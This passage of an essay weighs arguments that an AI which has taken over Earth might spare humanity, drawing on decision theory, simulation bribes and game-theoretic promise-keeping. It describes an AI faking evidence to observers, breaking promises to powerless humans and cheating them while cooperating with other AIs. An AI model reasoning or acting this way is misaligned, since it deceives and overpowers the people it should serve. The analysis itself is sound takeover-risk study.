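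It also leaves largely open how the AI would treat the people it kept. To learn how free people behave, the AI would have to leave some people free, but it could answer other questions by experimenting on people. Another commenter worries that arguments like the letter's reduce the risk of extinction only by increasing the risk of lives not worth living.

### Stronger agents that might be watching

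An AI that controlled the Earth might still be unsure whether something elsewhere could stop it. In proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), Turchin argues that alien AIs would judge an AI from Earth by its earlier conduct. He compares this to a family in which parents care for children who later care for children of their own. The open letter adds other possible judges, such as aliens who have picked up radio signals from Earth, a hidden AI that shares human values, and the AI's own distant offshoots, which might have to decide what to do with their maker.

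For this to work, a stronger agent has to exist with some reasonable probability, it has to be able to find out what happened to humans, and it has to prefer AIs that spared them. Whether it must actually find out depends on how the AI makes decisions. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe two theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that goes with the best range of outcomes. Causal decision theory does too, but holds fixed everything the agent cannot control. If $A$ is an act, $K$ a state of the world that the agent cannot affect and $u$ the value of the result, the theories rank acts by

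$$\text{Causal: } \sum_K \Pr(K)\,u(A,K) \qquad \text{Evidential: } \sum_K \Pr(K \mid A)\,u(A,K)$$

Suppose an AI would lose 1 unit by sparing humans, and would gain 100 if powerful AIs in other galaxies were gentle with weaker minds. If those AIs will never learn what it did, a causal reasoner has no reason to spare humans, because its choice cannot make them gentler. It would spare humans only if it thought there was more than a 1% chance that the other AIs would find out and reward it with the 100 units.

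An evidential reasoner might spare humans even if nobody could ever find out. If the distant AIs think much as it does, its own choice is evidence of what they choose. If sparing humans raises its estimate that those AIs are gentle from 50% to 52%, the increase is worth 2 units to it, more than the 1 unit it gives up. A rise to only 50.5% would be worth 0.5 units, which is too little to justify sparing them.

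The effect could also go the other way. Alien AIs that had killed their own makers might see living humans as a nuisance that could someday build a rival, and might prefer partners that waste nothing. An evidential reasoner could even take its own ruthlessness as a good sign, if it believed that ruthless AIs were the ones that survived. Suppose there is a 3% chance of meeting someone who would reward restraint with 100 units and a 1% chance of meeting someone who would impose an equal penalty for it. Restraint then gains 2 units on average, which is more than the AI gives up by showing it. If the two probabilities were swapped, restraint would lose 2 units on average, in addition to what the AI gives up. Nobody has evidence about aliens that would settle which set of probabilities is right.

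The letter offers one reason to expect that any powerful observers would favor restraint. Biological life still exists on Earth, so if they are watching, they evidently tolerate it, while nobody knows whether they would tolerate an AI that replaced it. An AI unsure what its observers prefer could also spare people for now, since it could kill them later but could not undo killing them.

Sparing humans may also do little to show aliens that an AI can be trusted. If sparing them takes as few resources as advocates say, an AI that planned to betray its alien partners would do it too, since the trust it won would be worth more than the resources it gave up. An AI might also fake the evidence, or keep people alive in terrible conditions and show visitors only those who seem happy. And gentleness toward creatures that pose no threat is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a competitor.

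David Matolcsi makes a more precise version of the argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose that humans in some other branch of history succeed in building an AI that shares their values. They could then run many simulations of worlds like ours in which an AI takes over. Any simulated AI that committed itself to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years would get ten real planets. The others would get a server to run on at best. An AI that had just taken over our world could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing humans gains it ten planets, and if not, it loses one. With a probability $s$ of being in such a simulation, it should spare them when

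$$10s > 1-s$$

which means when $s$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. This works for a causal reasoner too, because in the simulation the AI's behavior causes the reward.

Soares argues against the idea that clever decision theory makes AIs friendly in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Matolcsi quotes his objection that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Soares also suspects that humanity's fate is nearly settled already. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in $4 \times 10^{22}$ succeeds, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the chance is surely not that low, and that the AI should count all the histories that could have branched off in the last 200 years, not just those that branch from today.

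Another weak point in Matolcsi's plan is that it requires the AI to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to work out whether the world is real. A dominant AI that investigated first would forfeit the reward if it was in a simulation, but if it found out that it was not, it would have no further reason to hold back.

Aliens might also pay for humans. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners, though according to the supplement, the aliens might want only a copy of the record of Earth. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from outside payment or its own concern for them. A commenter gives motives involving aliens only a 5 to 10% chance, because the aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular and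 not accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

Of the four arguments, this is the only one in which someone has specified a reward for treating people well. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people free, minus a deduction for anyone it killed, and another ten for improving life on Earth in ways its inhabitants accepted. He would give it two for keeping only some people alive and free. But an AI would have to guess that its unknown judges had similar preferences, and the possible reward would matter less to it as it became more certain that nobody stronger existed.

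### Promises and reputation

A promise that an AI had reason to keep would protect people better than anything else discussed here, because they could choose what it covered. They might agree to let a young AI grow more powerful if it promised them a good life and a share of the universe. The AI would have to give something up to keep its word, but that might be worthwhile if others would then trust it.

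*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain when this works. Two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, they serve two years each, and if both inform, they serve three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Each is better off informing, whatever the other does.

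Repeating the game can change that. Suppose each prisoner stays silent until the other informs, and informs every time after that. Betrayal saves a prisoner one year now and costs him an extra year in every later round. With a discount factor of $\delta$, staying silent is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \le 1 + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. But this depends on the other prisoner being able to retaliate. If he can't, betrayal costs one year per round instead of two, and it is the better choice at any $\delta$. Patience, which could lead an AI to tax people instead of robbing them, gives it no reason to keep a promise to someone who cannot respond.

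The same is true in the last round of a game of known length, when there is no later round in which to retaliate. According to the supplement, a party that becomes dominant enough has reached its last round with the weaker side. Its main example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. Another is eighteenth-century Bengal, where the British East India Company backed the commander Mir Jafar's bid to become ruler and soon became the real ruler itself. The supplement acknowledges that many human rulers have rewarded their supporters generously, but attributes this to a sense of honor that AIs probably would not share.

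The obvious reply is that both sides could gain from a deal that an AI could not break. For example, a lab's AI would badly want the lab's help if a reckless rival company were two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity, and it might sincerely bind itself to repay that help. The supplement answers that people could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. It compares the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The car is worth buying only if it has more than an 80% chance of working, and a dealer who knows that the buyer can't check has an incentive to offer broken ones. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people would have to trust the tools. It might also change its view as it matured, much as adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the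 age of four.

AIs may be able to solve this problem among themselves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote simple programs that could read each other's code. One, called FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages, and neither needs a reputation or a second round. But people cannot read an AI's code well enough to predict what it will do as a superintelligence, so an AI could be reliable toward other AIs and still cheat humans. An AI can avoid the need for trust by paying people in advance, as in Thompson's credit model, but it will do that only if it wants something it cannot take.

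Other AIs might still care how a dominant AI treats people. The open letter warns that seizing human property would make them worry about their own. This is a reason for restraint while there are several powerful AIs. Even then, they may not see the treatment of humans as relevant to their own situation. European governments, for example, kept making treaties with one another while breaking their treaties with Native nations.

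A dominant AI has no such onlookers on Earth. It might, as the letter suggests, spare its makers so that its future offshoots would spare it. But an offshoot strong enough to overthrow the AI would face the same choice the AI had faced with humans, and could judge for itself whether that precedent was worth following.
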